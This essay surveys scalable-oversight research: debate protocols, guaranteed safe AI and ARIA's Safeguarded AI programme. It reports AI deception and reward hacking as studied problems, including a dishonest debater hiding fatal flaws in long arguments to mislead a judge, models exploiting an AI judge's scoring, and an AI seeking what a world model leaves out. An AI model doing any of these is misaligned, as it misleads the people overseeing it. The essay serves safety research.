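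A board game shows why the second debater helps. If a game lasts 100 moves with ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to play it, too many for any judge to examine. But suppose Alice claims the first player can force a win and Bob denies it. They can play one game, with Alice moving first, and the judge needs to look only at the final position. If Alice is right and plays perfectly, she wins whatever Bob does.

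The theorem assumes perfect play, which can take more computing power than anyone will ever have. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could find.

One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of primes, although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, then picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting the range, and the judge will almost always end up looking at a small range that contains no factor.

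The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. If an argument has 60 steps that all have to be right, and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each one, with independent errors, the judge should be only 55 per cent sure of the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't change its conclusion.

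### When neither debater can find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns points when she is right about the direction of Bob's errors and loses points when she is wrong.

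Suppose Alice offers Bob ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of his errors, so hiding flaws gains her very little.

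Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average over questions, Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low score with only moderately more computation than she uses. How much more he needs depends on the number of subclaims in each round, q, because his work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can cause only a small error in the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. If her argument isn't stable, Alice may lose even when she is right, because the rules reject some true answers to avoid accepting false ones, which is safer than the reverse.

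*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kind of argument. Bob may either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive or continue the debate on a subclaim chosen at random, with probabilities he can calculate. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her when fewer than half do, then at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support her, and a single random choice will find one of these at least a quarter of the time. If each cited paper rests on further papers, the debate has several levels, and Bob's random choice has to land on a faulty subclaim at every level.

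The table applies this reasoning to debates with 99 subclaims at each of three levels. The last column gives the average number of debates Bob needs to catch a dishonest Alice, in the worst case.

| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support her, and a majority is enough | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 of 99 papers support her, and a majority is enough | 3.9 | 59 |
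| 50 of 99 papers support her, and a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 |
| A proof with 99 steps, all of which must be right | 99 | 970,299 |

Debate saves no work on the proof, because the whole argument contains only 970,299 pieces to check. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better, as long as they treat human judgement as a black box that only returns an answer. This is one of the most useful results in the field, because it shows theorists that cleverer rules of this kind won't help much and that they will have to make assumptions about how people judge.

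The first proof of the prover-estimator theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and repaired the mistake. This took them about a year, while the flaw in OCB2 went unnoticed for 14 years.

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that Alice can always find a stable argument when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Banks made that judgement about mortgages and were badly wrong. In the comments on the post, Barnes praised the proof but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether hidden flaws are a problem for debate. Irving agreed and confirmed that the method needs Bob to know whatever Alice knows, which may not be true if she is a different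 or stronger model.

### Debate with real judges

A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find that strategy. Economists faced the same problem with markets, where an equilibrium can exist but prices may never reach it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on debate should therefore focus on learning. The newer debate rules may help because they make honesty the best policy for each debater whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

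Unlike most theories about future AI, debate can also be tested now. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model argue about unfamiliar technologies in front of people who had to choose between two statements. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from a single AI adviser made little difference. When AI models were the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that might be due to chance.

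The people clearly learned something, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Barnes had already argued that experimenters should ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats an alternative. The proofs hold only if judges are right about the simple claims at the end of a debate. A dishonest debater could exploit a judge's consistent bias, as banks exploited the rating agencies' models.

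Researchers have begun to use debate in training as well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge's scoring. The paper leaves to future work the tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, which are the tasks debate is meant for.

### A proof about a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI is a more ambitious idea with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what must not happen in it, and a verifier that accepts an AI's plan or controller only with a proof that it meets the specification in the model.

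A 100-litre water tank shows how the parts fit together. The specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, at most 5 litres flow in per minute, and an open drain can remove 8 litres per minute. An AI proposes a controller that opens the drain for the next minute whenever the tank holds more than 90 litres. The proof shows that the level never exceeds 95 litres. If the tank holds 90 litres or less, one minute adds at most 5. If it holds more than 90 but at most 95, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 3. The proof covers every pattern of inflow the world model allows, which no number of tests could do, and leaves a safety margin of 5 litres.

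If the drain gets blocked, the tank overflows even though the proof is still correct. Tacoma's designers calculated correctly for a wind that only pushed on the bridge, and the physicists who designed the Hanford reactor left out xenon. Both groups understood most of their system very well. A world model for powerful AI would need to include people, markets and other AI systems, which are harder to describe than a bridge, and the AI might look for whatever the model leaves out. Supporters propose a partial solution: use models that allow for a range of possibilities instead of a single prediction, and keep checking them against observations. But if the range is wide enough to be safe, it may be too wide for anyone to prove anything useful from it.

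ARIA put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use such proofs to control what other AI systems could do, and to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The programme has changed a great deal since then. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, stopped a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this work. He explains in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the skills anyway.

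Nora Ammann, the new director, reports in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the £18 million for that team went into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. The agency dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had started from the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and events had falsified it. A gatekeeper protects people only if everyone with dangerous AI uses one, and Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

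ARIA's programme now aims first to prove that software written by AI systems is secure. This is more modest than proving that an AI system will behave well in the world, and far more likely to succeed by the end of 2027, when the programme closes, because people can write a program to fit a proof. The loss of HMS Captain is a warning about the part that ARIA gave up, because it shows that a correct calculation of danger does not prevent a disaster unless the people in charge have to act on it.

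### What if proofs cost almost nothing?

All of these programmes need proofs, and AI systems now produce them quickly. In May 2026 Yudhister Kumar argued that this favours safety. Kumar expected AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, well before it could automate AI research. In the interval, he expected, people could verify and understand AI systems faster than they could build more capable ones. Guarantees matter most if alignment is hard, so Kumar thought that easily produced proofs would help most in the worst cases. Kumar also thought that very few people were preparing to use this opportunity, and that the field lacked talent and organisations more than money.

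The claim that theory helps safety more than it helps capability is less obvious. The argument for it is that engineers can make a model more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, while a safety method may have to work every time. But someone objected in the discussion that a full understanding of singular learning theory might also lead to better training methods. μP is a precedent, because it made large models cheaper to train without specifically improving safety.

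Kumar's forecast about mathematics has held up well. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026). A translation into the proof language Lean was ready a day later. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), published the same month, presents a result that began with a proof by an Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow essentially as the square of the list's length, and had based many other results on that assumption. The new result shows that the exponent is at most 1.9992 rather than 2.

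For a list of a million numbers, a change of that size in the exponent would save about 1 per cent of the time, so it has little practical use. But it shows that making proofs easier to produce can also remove guarantees. Security proofs assume that certain problems are hard, and AI systems can now attack such assumptions as readily as they can build on them.

These problems had exact statements long before an AI solved them. One reader told Kumar that few of the problems mathematicians can now state exactly would make AI much less dangerous if solved, and that turning a scientific or philosophical question into mathematics is usually most of the work. Another expected AI to become superhuman at proving things without becoming good at inventing concepts, and thought that alignment needs concepts more than guarantees. Kumar largely accepted the second point, but replied that people can develop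 concepts faster if they can immediately test a definition's consequences. Kumar also thought some problems, such as breaking a neural network into its working parts, were much closer to an exact statement than others.

Experiments on AI research support the critics' view. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents had a way to measure each fault, so they could try a method, see its score and try again.

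There is no such score for judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, and the best of several models is more likely to have been lucky, so it may have had little judgement. Sarah Wang (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, which scored near chance or below it. The models that are so good at proofs haven't obviously become better at judging research. With only 92 pairs the figures are rough, though, and the experts' choices may turn out to be wrong.

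Even if proofs come to take little effort, people will still have to decide whether a specification for a safe AI system is right, but a prover could help them. It can search for a system that satisfies the specification but does something terrible. This could reveal flaws that people had missed, such as a specification for a sorting program that can be met by returning an empty list, or a definition of a good reasoner that allows it to produce nonsense for a trillion days. However, the prover can't decide which of the systems it finds are terrible, and people will find this harder to judge as the systems get cleverer.
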